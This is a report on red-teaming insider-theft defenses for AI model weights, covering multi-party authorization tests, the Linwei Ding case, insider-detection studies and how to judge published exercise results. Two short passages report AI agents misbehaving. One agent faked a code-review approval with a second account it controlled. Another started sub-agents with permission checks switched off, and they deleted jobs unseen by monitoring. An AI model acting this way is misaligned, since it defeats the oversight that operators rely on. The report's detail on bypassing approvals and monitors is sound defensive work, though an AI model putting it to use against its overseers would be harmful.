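Anthropic has publicly recommended multi-party authorization since July 2023. Its *Frontier Model Security* describes a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs it must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that even new AI companies without large resources could do this.

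The two-party control that Anthropic uses for model weights automates this. It requires a physical security key, a justification, and a second person's approval at the time of the request, and access expires automatically. Anthropic also expects the control to leave its security staff with less to monitor. By February 2026, Anthropic was applying it to other sensitive resources. Anthropic redacted part of its note on the control, so outsiders can't tell what exceptions exist.

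The principle of multi-party authorization predates its use by AI companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it "dual authorization" or two-person control, meaning that a system carries out certain commands only if two authorized people approve. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* presents it as a defense against insiders. It suggests rotating the approval duty among staff to make collusion harder, and tells organizations to consider the risk of delay where public safety depends on an immediate response.

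Google (2024) has published a more detailed account of how it protects the services it runs. Its staff don't hold powerful roles permanently. An eligible employee who needs one requests temporary membership, which typically lasts less than a day, and another authorized person must approve the request. For sufficiently sensitive services, the employee must justify the request by referring to an ongoing emergency. Google tries to make such requests unnecessary by automating routine work, and a security team audits every grant for its most critical services.

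### What one stolen account can show

An exercise can separately test whether the software enforces multi-party authorization, whether approvers refuse bad requests, and whether anyone can reach the weights without making a request.

If a tester takes over a researcher's account, requests the stand-in weights with a flimsy reason, and is refused, the company learns only that one approver refused one request. It doesn't learn whether another approver would have refused, whether the software would have stopped a tester who skipped the request, or whether a backup program can read the same file without approval. If the tester doesn't have the researcher's security key, the attempt may end before any approver sees the request.

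Multi-party authorization is meant to stop a thief who has stolen one account. A thief who holds two accounts, or who can use an emergency login, is harder to stop, so the planner needs to test each case separately.

### Whether the software enforces the rule

The tester can try to break each step of the process in turn.

| Step | What the tester tries | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Security key | A request with the right password but no key | The system rejects it |
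| Justification | A blank reason, or a reference to finished or unrelated work | The system rejects it |
| Second person's approval | Approving one's own request, or reusing an approval for a different file | The system rejects it |
| Expiry | Keeping a file transfer running past the deadline | The system cuts it off |

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues based on practice at Google, recommends tying each request to a record such as a support ticket. Software can then check the justification by confirming that the ticket exists and concerns the data in question. It can't reliably check a justification that the employee enters as free text.

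The expiry of an approval may not stop a transfer that is already under way. NIST notes that withdrawing a person's access to a file may not take effect until that person next tries to open it. Someone copying a large file needs to open it only once, so the tester should start a transfer shortly before the deadline and see whether it stops. Even if it does, the approved period may be too long. In eight hours at 100 Mbit/s, an employee with approved access could send out 360 gigabytes, more than a third of a one-terabyte file.

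If only the request page enforces the approval rule, an account that already has permission to read the storage system can bypass it. Google avoids this by configuring protected systems to accept commands only from a proxy, an intermediary program that checks for approval and logs every request. The tester should check for this gap by trying to read the stand-in weights without going through the approval system.

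Software may also count accounts when the company means to count people. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several AI models that had internet access and reduced safeguards. In the most serious case, ai.rud.is reports, an agent submitted a change containing hidden malicious code to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval. Anyone can open several accounts on a public site, but a company can tie each internal account to one employee and one security key. The tester should check that the company has done this, including for administrators, who often have a second account for privileged work.

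Engineers can run all of these tests openly, because warning people doesn't change how the software behaves. They can also automate them. Barrett and colleagues suggest describing what each kind of employee should be able to do, then checking every change to code or permissions against that description before it takes effect.

### Whether approvers refuse bad requests

Testing approvers is like running a survey, because one approver's decision is weak evidence of how the others would decide. The control team could send 40 requests for the stand-in weights over several months, each with a reason that a careful colleague should reject, such as a project that ended last year. If approvers accept two of them, the measured error rate is 5 percent, but with so few requests, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 17 percent.

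Even if approvers refused all 40 requests, the upper end of the interval would still be about 9 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 370 refusals in a row.

A thief can ask more than once, so even a 5 percent error rate can give them a good chance of approval. If each request has an independent 5 percent chance of approval and refusals raise no alarm, the chance of at least one approval in 14 requests is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51 percent. Across the confidence interval for the error rate, that chance ranges from 8 to 93 percent.

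The company can reduce this risk considerably by investigating refusals. Suppose half of all refusals lead someone to block the account before the next request. The chance that a request fails and the thief can still try again is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. The thief's overall chance of success is 0.05 × (1 + 0.475 + 0.475² + …), or just under 10 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of refusals that lead to a block.

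| Share of refusals that get the account blocked | Chance of at least one approval in 14 requests |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| One in ten | 31% |
| Half | 10% |
| All | 5% |

In this example, investigating every refusal is as effective as limiting the thief to a single request. The control team should therefore record how many of the 38 refusals the approvers reported and how soon anyone investigated them. It should count ignored requests separately, because an approver who doesn't answer a suspicious request withholds approval but gives nobody a reason to investigate.

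An average approval rate can hide one careless approver. If 19 of 20 approvers refuse every bad request and the last approves everything, the average is also 5 percent. A thief who can choose whom to ask and tries 14 different people has a 14 in 20 chance, or 70 percent, of reaching the careless one. If every request from the thief's team goes to the same approver, the chance is 5 percent however often the thief asks. The record should show who approved each request and how the system chose that person.

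Approvers may also find it hard to refuse some colleagues. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing at their desk. They advise companies to make sure that people can say no before building such a system. To test whether seniority affects approvals, the control team could send half of the 40 requests in the name of a senior employee who has agreed to take part. If both approvals went to requests in that employee's name, that would be weak evidence of an effect, since it would happen about one time in four even if seniority made no difference.

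The company also needs to know how approvers treat genuine requests. Approvers who refuse everything would catch all 40 bad requests, but researchers who can't get their work done will press for exceptions. A useful report would give the share of genuine requests that approvers refused and how long requesters usually waited for an answer.

### Whether to warn the approvers

Approvers who expect a test will probably be more careful than usual, so a good result may not reflect how they normally behave. A bad result is more informative, because approvers who accept 5 percent of bad requests after a warning would probably accept more without one.

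Testing approvers without warning gives a more realistic figure, but it takes staff time and harms trust. The time is minor, since 40 requests at five minutes each take less than three and a half hours in total. The harm to trust is more serious because the company is deceiving its own staff with requests that seem to come from colleagues, and an approver who accepts one may feel tricked or fear for their job. Approvers may also start to treat genuine urgent requests as possible traps. The control team can watch for this by comparing how long requests wait for approval before and after the test.

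A reasonable compromise is for the company to tell approvers, when they take on the role, that test requests may arrive at any time, without announcing dates. This may make approvers more alert, but the alertness should last as long as the tests continue, and it applies to requests from real thieves too. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for a single mistake, and report results for the group as a whole. It can privately offer a careless approver more training or remove that person from the role.

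The volume of genuine requests limits how many bad ones a company can hide among them. Adding 40 bad requests to a quarter with 500 genuine ones increases the approvers' work by 8 percent and may go unnoticed, but adding 40 to a quarter with 20 would triple their work and reveal the test. Google describes grants for its most sensitive roles as exceedingly rare, so a company with a similar policy could send only a few test requests a year and would have to rely more on auditing each real grant.

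Some approvers will check a strange request by calling the colleague whose name is on it. The company wants this behavior, so the colleague should truthfully say they never sent the request, and the control team should record a refusal. Because the approver now knows about the test and may tell others, the team should space out the requests and analyze later results separately from earlier ones.

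### Collusion and compromised approvers

Two-person rules assume that few people will conspire. The Missouri Office of Administration's security guideline *CC Separation of Duties* describes collusion as "much less likely than one person engaging alone in inappropriate behavior". An exercise can't test this assumption, because testers who work together have been instructed to.

In a two-tester scenario, one tester requests the stand-in weights and the other approves the request. If the approver is authorized and the requester can choose them, the request is bound to succeed, so its success isn't a finding. The scenario instead tests whether anyone audits the grant afterwards, how long that takes, and whether the egress limits stop the file from leaving. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop such a pair, since its stated protections don't cover "sophisticated" insiders.

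The test can also show whether the company makes it hard for a thief to get an accomplice as approver or auditor. If the system picks the approver at random from 20 people, a thief with one accomplice has a 5 percent chance of reaching that accomplice with each request, and otherwise an honest colleague sees it. Barrett and colleagues say that Google usually has teams review their own emergency access, because teammates know the work well enough to notice even well-disguised actions. An accomplice on the same team may end up as the reviewer, though, so someone outside the team should review the access as well.

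An approver whose computer is compromised, unlike one who colludes, is honest and may notice the attack. In this scenario, a tester controls the requester's account and an approver's computer, and tries to approve the request without the approver's help. The exercise should check whether the approver has to touch a physical key, whether the system notifies them of an approval in their name, and whether they report it.

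The two compromises may not be independent. Barrett and colleagues point out that everyone involved in an approval often uses the same centrally managed type of workstation, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise several or all. Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance of taking over any given workstation. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.04 percent chance of taking over two particular workstations. If the same flaw gives access to every workstation, the chance of taking over both is still 2 percent, and adding a third approver with the same kind of machine wouldn't lower it. Barrett and colleagues suggest having the requester also confirm risky operations on a separate, hardened phone. The phone doesn't stop a dishonest requester, so the company still needs a second person to approve the request.

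Requiring approval from a third person helps more against collusion. In Nevo's example of 50 employees who can read the weights, the chance that enough of them are willing to collude falls from about 26 percent to about 8 percent when a third person must approve.

A third person also helps against honest mistakes, but only if the two approvers decide separately. If each independently accepts 5 percent of bad requests, both will accept 0.25 percent of them, and the chance that at least one of 14 unreported requests succeeds is about 3 percent. If the second approver sees the first approval and goes along with it half the time, both accept 2.5 percent and the chance rises to about 30 percent. The control team can test for this influence by showing some approvers a request that a colleague seems to have approved already.

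Extra approvers slow down work, which adds to the pressure for exceptions, so they make most sense for rare and dangerous actions. Copying the full weights is one such action, and RAND recommends that several people approve each copy. A company could apply the same rule to changes in the approval system itself.

### Reaching the weights without a request

Multi-party authorization does not stop a thief who can read the weights without requesting approval. The planner should therefore begin by listing every account and program that can do so, including any that can read the regular backups of weights that RAND recommends.

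Automated accounts are approved in advance. For these accounts, the company can follow NIST's suggestion to limit when and for how long an account may operate, and to look for unusual use. A tester who controls such an account could read the stand-in weights at an odd hour or from an unusual machine and measure how long the defenders take to notice.

AI agents make it harder to distinguish people from automated accounts. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company's monitoring didn't cover those agents, so it found out from the missing jobs. Weights were not involved, but a tester should check whether an employee's approved access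 to weights passes to every agent they start.

#### Emergency access

Most companies need a way to act when the normal approval system is broken or too slow. NIST describes this as an "audited override", which only certain roles may use under conditions that the organization has set in advance. For its most critical services, Google requires a second person's approval even in emergencies, unless the approval system has locked everyone out. Staff can then use special keys, which Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google logs complete transcripts of those sessions.

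Barrett and colleagues write that a motivated and knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record emergency access sessions, and that even a full transcript can be hard to audit. They recommend that companies restrict emergency access to a few people and specific locations, monitor it closely and regularly test that it works.

A tester with an on-call engineer's role would declare a false emergency and try to read the stand-in weights. The control team would record whether the login gave access to the weights, who received an alert, and how long it took someone to ask what the emergency was. Restoring a broken service usually means restarting programs or undoing a change. It seldom requires a person to copy the weights, so a developer could probably exclude copying from most emergency access.

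#### Administrators of the approval system

Administrators maintain the list of approvers and set how long access lasts. An administrator who can change these settings alone can bypass multi-party authorization without giving anyone a false justification. The tester, acting as an administrator, should try to add an approver, exempt an account, extend an expiry time and turn off the authorization requirement. Each change should require a second person's approval.

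Commercial software already offers multi-party authorization. Google Workspace's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025) describes a feature that requires one administrator to approve another's sensitive changes, such as changes to the single sign-on system. Administrators can choose which settings need approval, so a tester should check that changing this selection also requires approval.

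An administrator who can make these changes should not be able to alter or delete the records of them. NIST's separation of duties control, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, includes keeping the people who administer access from also administering audits. A tester who manages to change a setting should therefore also try to delete the record of the change. The central log of AI development work that Anthropic aims to have by January 2027 would be a natural place to store a second copy of these records.

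#### Changes to code that reads the weights

A program that serves a model has permission to read its weights. Anyone who can change the program may be able to make it send the weights elsewhere, so code review is also a way of authorizing access to the weights.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company applies multi-party authorization to programs with access to sensitive data. At least one engineer other than the author reviews each change, and the system only starts programs built from reviewed code. Developers can override this check in an emergency, but the system records the code and alerts the central security team and the team responsible for the program. Google makes an exception for some work that doesn't suit review in advance, including the iterative development of machine-learning code, and uses other controls there. At an AI developer, a similar exception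 could cover much of the daily work around the weights, so a tester should find out which programs rely on it and what the other controls catch.

Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to code repositories that hold weights or security systems, and makes particular teams responsible for the most critical parts. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, including minor updates to changes a reviewer has already approved. These updates are worth testing separately, because a reviewer may look less closely the second time.

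The control team can test reviewers much as it tests approvers. It submits changes that would make a program write a harmless marker somewhere it shouldn't, and counts how many the reviewers approve. An AI reviewer is easier to test than a person because repeated tests can tire people and make them trust their colleagues less. If an AI reviewer missed 20 of 400 bad changes, its estimated error rate would be 5 percent, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 8 percent. But a thief who finds one kind of change that the model misses may be able to use it every time, so the company should look at what the 20 missed changes had in common.

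## Simulating an insider's behavior

A tester who logs in with a researcher's account can open everything the researcher can open. A real researcher who decided to steal the weights would also know where the company keeps things, have colleagues who trust them, and be able to wait months. An exercise that gives the tester only the account tests permissions well, but it can give misleading results about whether the company would catch an insider.

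### What an account leaves out

Knowledge is the easiest of these to supply. A tester who doesn't know where the weights are has to search for them, which can set off alarms. Suppose each system searched has a 3 percent chance of producing an alarm that someone reads. A tester who searches 20 systems has a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one such alarm, while an employee who goes straight to the right system has a 3 percent chance. To keep the exercise from overstating how well its monitoring detects insiders, the company can give the tester design documents and a few days with someone who has done the job. The briefing should cover only what a person in that role would know.

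Testers can't create the trust that exists between colleagues, so they have to use a real employee's. If a long-serving employee agrees to take part, the tester can send messages in that person's name to see how much colleagues will do for someone they know. This works for a single written request, but less well if the colleague calls back or wants to talk at lunch, unless the employee plays the part in person.

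A patient insider is harder to detect because slow theft looks more like ordinary work. Suppose a researcher opens 200 files on a normal day and wants to copy 300 documents. Copying them in a week adds 60 files a day, or 30 percent, but spreading the work over 12 weeks adds only five a day. A 12-week exercise is long enough to test whether alarms catch slow copying, but too short to show what an insider could do by waiting for a promotion, access granted by mistake or an approver's vacation. A tester who spends four hours a week on a year-long exercise uses about 200 hours, less than half the 480 hours a full-time tester works in 12 weeks. Keeping the exercise secret for a year is harder than staffing it.

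A real insider also does a job, so a tester's account with no meetings, code changes or email stands out to a human reviewer. Software that compares people with their own past behavior can miss the same account, because a new account has no past behavior to compare. The best remedy is to have a real employee continue their normal work and add the scripted theft to it. That employee needs close supervision, because they learn how to steal the weights.

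An exercise can't give a tester a real insider's motive. The tester has permission, a salary and a letter explaining the exercise in case security staff stop them, so they won't panic, confide in a friend or lose their nerve. The company also can't learn from an exercise how many of its employees would steal for money or because someone threatened their family. It should not try to find out by putting real pressure on staff, which would be cruel and might turn one of them into an insider threat. It can imitate some of the outward signs, such as a resignation or an undisclosed second job, and check whether anyone connects them.

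### The case of Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, produced an unusually detailed public record of an insider at an AI company. Ding took documents about Google's AI chips and data centers, but the charges did not involve model weights.

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) dates Ding's first upload to May 21, 2022. Ding worked on software for Google's data centers, and his job gave him permission to read confidential documents about them. He copied their contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. By May 2, 2023, he had taken more than 1,000 files. During this period a Chinese startup offered him the post of chief technology officer, and by the end of May 2023 he had founded another Chinese startup himself, without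 telling Google about either.

Google had several defenses that might have caught Ding. It monitored and logged certain data transfers, and its software raised an alarm if an employee's badge and login were used in different places. According to the indictment, the way Ding copied the files helped him evade immediate detection.

Google did detect a later upload, which Ding made from China to a second personal account on December 2, 2023. When an investigator questioned him on December 8, he said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* states that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so he downloaded them after signing the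 statement.

Google uncovered the rest on about December 29, when it learned that Ding had presented himself as a startup's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was about 19 months old. It also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China.

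In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A judge threw out the espionage convictions on August 20 (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*), and on September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

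Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If that is right, a large company's monitoring failed to detect a fairly clumsy thief for more than a year and a half. More careful thieves may never appear in court records.

### Ding's conduct as a test scenario

A developer could base an exercise on the case, with a consenting employee playing Ding. The documents would be harmless and carry a hidden mark so that the control team could recognize them wherever they turned up.

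| What Ding did | Version for the exercise | What the control team records |
|---|---|---|
| Copied documents into another format and uploaded them over almost a year | The employee moves marked documents in the same way, a few a day for 12 weeks | Whether anyone notices, and after how many documents |
| Worked for other companies without telling Google | The control team puts up a web page naming the employee as the founder of an invented startup | Whether security staff find the page |
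| Had a colleague scan his badge | The employee asks a colleague to do the same | Whether the colleague refuses or reports it, and whether anyone compares badge and login records |
| Explained away the upload that Google noticed | The employee makes one obvious upload and gives the same explanation | Whether investigators search the employee's earlier activity |
| Resigned soon after an investigation | The employee hands in a false resignation | Whether anyone reviews or reduces their access |

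The fourth row is probably the most valuable. Google noticed one upload within six days but didn't find the earlier ones in its own records until three weeks later. The exercise should continue after the first alarm so that the control team can measure how far back the investigators look.

The badge request needs care because it deceives someone who thinks they are helping a friend. The company should protect that colleague in the same way it protects an approver who accepts a test request. The employee's manager may also need to know that the resignation is false, or the company could start hiring a replacement.

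The scenario needs changes before it can test the controls on weights. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that Ding stole more than 2,000 pages. At 100 kilobytes a page, that is about 200 megabytes, which would take 27 minutes to send at 1 megabit per second. A one-terabyte model would take three months. An egress limit that stops the theft of weights would therefore not have stopped Ding, and his method of copying text into notes would not work on weights.

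An insider at an AI developer may also have less access than Ding did. His lawyers argued that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). They had reason to stress that figure because they wanted to show that Google had not protected its secrets, but Ding clearly had permission to read what he took. At a developer with a weight enclave and multi-party authorization, a similar engineer might have to cross a boundary or persuade a second person. The exercise should therefore include a stage in which the employee tries to obtain the stand-in weights. The Ding case is evidence about how companies watch and question their staff, but it provides little evidence about whether an enclave or multi-party authorization would hold.

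### Planting insiders in real activity data

An exercise like this produces a single result, for one person playing a thief. A company can test its monitoring many more times by adding invented insiders' actions to its real activity records and checking whether its software detects them. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this kind funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

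The data came from a business that the researchers could not name, with about 5,500 monitored computer users. Software on the users' machines recorded logins, file access, emails, messages, printing and web browsing, about 1,000 actions per person per day. A separate red team wrote scenarios based on known insider cases and added the fictional thieves' actions to the records of real employees whose normal work fit the scenario. The researchers received the answers only after submitting their results.

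In the main scenario, three insiders used messages and email to plan the theft of company secrets and start a rival firm. The red team planted 13 malicious users in the records for September 2012 and six in those for October. The detection software scored how suspicious each person's activity was on each day (a "person-day"). With about 22 working days in a month, it had to rank roughly 120,000 person-days. The table shows how many malicious person-days two of the methods ranked near the top.

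| Method | Month | Malicious person-days | Found in top 50 | Found in top 1,000 | Found in top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search for unusual behavior | September | 98 | 2 | 11 | 72 |
| General search for unusual behavior | October | 44 | 2 | 11 | 37 |
| Search for a small group stealing secrets under a leader | September | 98 | 9 | 46 | 48 |
| Search for a small group stealing secrets under a leader | October | 44 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

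The general method scored best in October, when it had a 97.9 percent chance of ranking a random malicious day above a random innocent one. But innocent days were so much more common that security staff who checked the 1,000 top-ranked days, about 45 every working day, would have found 11 of the 44 malicious days and 989 innocent ones. They might not have needed to find all 44, since one suspicious day can be enough to expose a person and, through their messages, the people working with them.

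The result is more encouraging for weights if few people can read them. If 50 people at a developer have that access, their activity adds up to about 1,100 person-days a month. Staff could review all of them with roughly the work that reviewing the top 1,000 would have taken in the study, though they would still have to recognize a theft that looked like normal work.

Combining weak signals helped a great deal. Removing the 29 measures that varied least across all users lowered the general method's score for September from 97.0 to 79.3 percent. A developer that tests its alarms one at a time could therefore underestimate what they would detect together.

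The specialized method did well at the top of the list partly because it targeted the kind of behavior the red team had planted. The method and the planted behavior were both based on documented cases of past insiders, so a thief with a new approach might have escaped detection. A method that flagged unusual web use did no better than chance because the planted thieves hardly used the web. It might have done best in a different scenario. Senator and colleagues made a similar point about their own scores, called for repeated tests with different thieves, and said their system was not yet ready for deployment.

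The researchers also treated all the real employees' activity as innocent, so any real thief flagged among them would have counted as a false alarm. The red team created the planted thieves by adding activity to a real person's ordinary day, but a real thief might neglect their work or change their habits to hide.

Members of the same team tested a later version on eight months of real activity. Young, Memory and colleagues reported in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that a combination of methods could find many kinds of planted insider without advance information about what to look for. This partly addresses the worry about detectors that match the test, although the insiders were still invented.

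Both studies are old, and their detection rates are a poor guide to what an AI developer would detect in 2026. An employee there may have an AI agent that opens thousands of files in a morning under the employee's account, so unusual activity would be harder to define. The method is still useful. A developer could add simulated records of 200 insiders stealing slowly to copies of its own logs and measure how many its software detects, then use a live exercise to test how its staff respond to an alarm.

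### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

US nuclear security has a much longer record of regular exercises against a defined attacker. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, each site must be able to defeat attackers who fit the "design-basis threat", an official description of their characteristics, equipment and tactics. Power plants must protect against sabotage. Two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium must also prevent its theft, which makes them the closest parallel to an AI developer.

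The commission tests each site every three years, normally with two exercises. Inspectors first study the site's defenses and work through attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving members of the US special operations forces. A mock attacking force carries out the scenarios with simulated weapons while a team of the site's guards tries to stop it. A second team stays out of the exercise and continues to protect the site.

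In 2025 the commission ran 33 such exercises. It judged the defense effective in 30 and ineffective in two. In the other, which it called marginal, the guards prevented the loss of a complete set of vital equipment, but the attackers simulated destroying part of it. These results are better evidence about the industry than about any one site, because guards who would fail one time in five would still have a 64 percent chance of passing both of their site's exercises.

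The public report does not mention inside help in any of the exercises and leaves the details to a nonpublic annex, so the public can't tell how the sites would do against an attack assisted by an employee. The commission checks the reliability of staff through separate inspections. In 2025 it completed 12 inspections of how plants decide who may have access and 12 of their fitness-for-duty programs, with three findings in all. Because a tester can't reproduce a real insider's motive, an AI developer will probably also need both exercises to test its technical controls and regular reviews of how it screens and supports its staff.

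Defining the attacker in advance also works well for exercises that test defenses against weight theft. A developer could specify one employee who helps an outside group, and run the exercise twice. In the first run, the employee only answers the testers' questions about where things are. In the second, the employee also acts for them, for example by approving a request or ignoring an alarm. The difference between the results would show how much the developer depends on that employee's honesty.

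Developers could also borrow the commission's fourth grade, "indeterminate", for exercises whose outcome nobody can judge because an anomaly distorted them too much. The grade would suit an exercise in which a colleague realizes halfway through that the false insider is a tester.

Other parts of nuclear security practice transfer badly to AI developers. Guards in a mock attack know it is an exercise and face attackers who have to reach a physical target, whereas an insider at an AI developer can work quietly for a year among people who suspect nothing. A fuel facility can also detect theft by checking its stock of uranium, but copying weights leaves the original files in place, so a developer has to find the theft in its records of who read them.

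The nuclear program is also becoming more like the self-run exercises of AI developers. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the commission plans to stop running the mock attacks itself and instead have a federal inspector observe a single exercise that each site conducts. It expects sites to focus on finding their own deficiencies.

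## Judging a reported exercise

Outsiders usually learn about an exercise from a few lines in a developer's safety report or on its website. Suppose a developer writes, "Over the past year, a leading security firm simulated sophisticated attacks on our systems. It did not obtain model weights." This would be true of a long exercise in which every control held, but also of a week's work in which the testers never got beyond the office network.

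### Seven facts to look for

The table lists the facts missing from the statement. For each, it gives one answer that would be evidence that the developer's defenses work and one that would leave this in doubt.

| Missing fact | Supports the defenses | Leaves them in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | A program that can already read the weights | An ordinary laptop |
| Testers' skill and time | Five specialists for 12 weeks | Two generalists for one week |
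| Controls reached | Segmentation, multi-party authorization and egress limits | Segmentation only |
| Leg-ups | Two, after which the egress limits still held | None, so the exercise ended at the first control that held |
| Stand-in weights | A realistic file in the enclave, none of which left | No such file |
| Time to detection | Two hours | Nobody noticed in 12 weeks |
| Changes since the exercise | None that affect the enclave | A new data center with its own copy of the weights |

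The laptop is in the doubtful column because testers who start there and fail may never have reached the inner controls. A developer that reports only one starting point has also covered only part of its risk.

A reader can't judge how hard the testers tried from words like "leading" and "sophisticated". Five people who each work 60 days spend 300 person-days on an attack, while two who each work five days spend 10. A reader should also ask what the developer forbade, because a team that may not deceive staff or touch the live training cluster can't try some of a thief's best routes. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe security red teams as often under-resourced and restricted, with no common standard for their work.

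A report that doesn't say whether testers received leg-ups can make defenses look weaker or stronger than the exercise showed. If testers reached the egress limits only because the control team gave them an account in the enclave, a reader who doesn't know this will assume that segmentation failed. If they had no leg-ups and stopped at the first control that held, a reader may assume that the later controls work, even though the exercise didn't test them.

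The claim that testers "did not obtain model weights" means little if they had nothing to take. Nobody should let testers remove the real weights, so they can only carry out a theft if the exercise includes a stand-in file. Even then, the result depends on how much of the file they must remove for the developer to count it as a theft. If only a complete copy counts, testers could remove 900 gigabytes of a one-terabyte file and the developer could still report that no theft took place.

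Readers need to know the time to detection to judge what a failed theft implies about a patient thief. Imagine an intruder who has a 10 percent chance each month of finding a way to the weights. If the defenders never notice, the intruder has a 72 percent chance of finding one within a year. If they remove the intruder after a week, the chance is about 2 percent. A 12-week exercise would probably end without a theft in either case, so a reader who knows only the outcome can't tell whether the defenders noticed the intruder.

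An exercise's results also go out of date as the developer's systems change. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that a change opens a new route to the weights, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one opens within a year. The 5 percent figure is invented for illustration, but frontier developers change their systems quickly, and Anthropic has said that new computing sites make its weights harder to protect.

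A report of a successful theft needs less detail, because one success proves that a route existed on that date. MITRE's short account of the Microsoft red team exercise doesn't answer most of these questions, but it does establish that the team was able to copy out a model file.

### Two reports of one exercise

The developer's two sentences could summarize this invented exercise. Four specialists from an outside firm worked for 12 weeks, from March to May 2026, starting from an ordinary employee's laptop. Their target was a one-terabyte stand-in for the model weights, and removing 100 gigabytes would have counted as a theft. A fuller report would let a reader judge each control separately.

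| What the fuller report adds | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| The testers entered the research systems on day 6, and nobody noticed | Segmentation failed at that boundary, and so did detection |
| They spent the next 14 working days trying to enter the enclave, then received a leg-up | The enclave's boundary held against a serious effort |
| They asked for the weights twice; approvers refused both times but reported neither request | Two refusals are weak evidence, and a thief could have kept asking |
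| After a second leg-up, they sent data out at 10 Mbit/s; defenders blocked it after about nine hours, when 40 gigabytes had left | The block came in time at that speed |
| In June the developer closed the route into the research systems, but nobody has tested the repair | The repair may work, but there is no evidence yet |

The short statement is still accurate, because 40 gigabytes is below the developer's threshold. But it omits an unnoticed intrusion into the research systems and two suspicious requests that nobody followed up. It also omits the good result for the enclave's boundary, which a customer or regulator would most want to know.

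Even in the fuller report, the testers tried only one transfer speed. At 100 Mbit/s, they would have moved out about 400 gigabytes during a nine-hour delay, four times the threshold. An alarm based on volume would probably go off sooner at that speed, but the developer hasn't measured how much sooner.

A developer that publishes the fuller report will look worse than a competitor that publishes two vague sentences. Readers who count admitted failures therefore encourage companies to say less. Counting the controls for which each company has published any result would be fairer. By that measure, the developer with the fuller report has results for four controls, if detection is counted as one, and its competitor has none.

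Some details of an exercise would help thieves, and a developer should keep a route secret at least until it has closed it. But none of the facts in the table identifies a product, an account or a flaw. CISA revealed far more about how its teams got through internal networks, although it could protect the organizations by leaving out their names, which a developer reporting on itself can't do. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies' concerns about proprietary information shouldn't limit what assessors examine. They suggest using assessors with security clearances and giving different readers different levels of detail. A developer could publish answers to the seven questions and show the routes only to a regulator or reviewer.

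### What four failed attempts show

Suppose a developer reports four attempts, none of which ended in a theft. If each attempt had the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts were independent, the chance that all four would fail is (1 − *p*)^4. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^4 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

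If all four attempts fail, the testers' true success rate could still be as high as about 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Four failures are more likely at lower rates. At a rate of 30 percent, for example, they would happen 24 percent of the time. The table gives this upper limit for other numbers of attempts.

| Attempts, all of which failed | Highest success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
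| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 53 percent is an upper limit, not a best guess. A reader who first treated every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would expect a rate of about 17 percent after four failures. Evidence from direct tests of single controls might lower that estimate further. The upper limit is useful because it shows how little four failures rule out.

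Running more exercises lowers the limit slowly. At 12 weeks each, 59 exercises in a row would take more than 13 years. A developer therefore can't establish a low success rate with full exercises alone, and should be wary of quoting such a rate.

The calculation also favors the developer because real attempts are rarely independent. The same firm may carry out several, using the same methods each time. For an extreme example, suppose half of all capable teams know a technique that always gets the weights out, and the other half have no chance. If the developer hires a different random team for each of four attempts, all four will fail only about 6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if it hires one random team for all four. The single team's last three attempts add no information, so the developer is left with the 95 percent limit for a single attempt.

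An exercise tests a control only in the attempts that reach it. If only one of four attempts reached the egress limits, the developer has tested those limits once.

A reader should also ask how many exercises the developer ran but didn't report. If each exercise has a 50 percent chance of ending in a theft, a developer that runs four has a 94 percent chance of getting at least one without a theft, which it can then publish.

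### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

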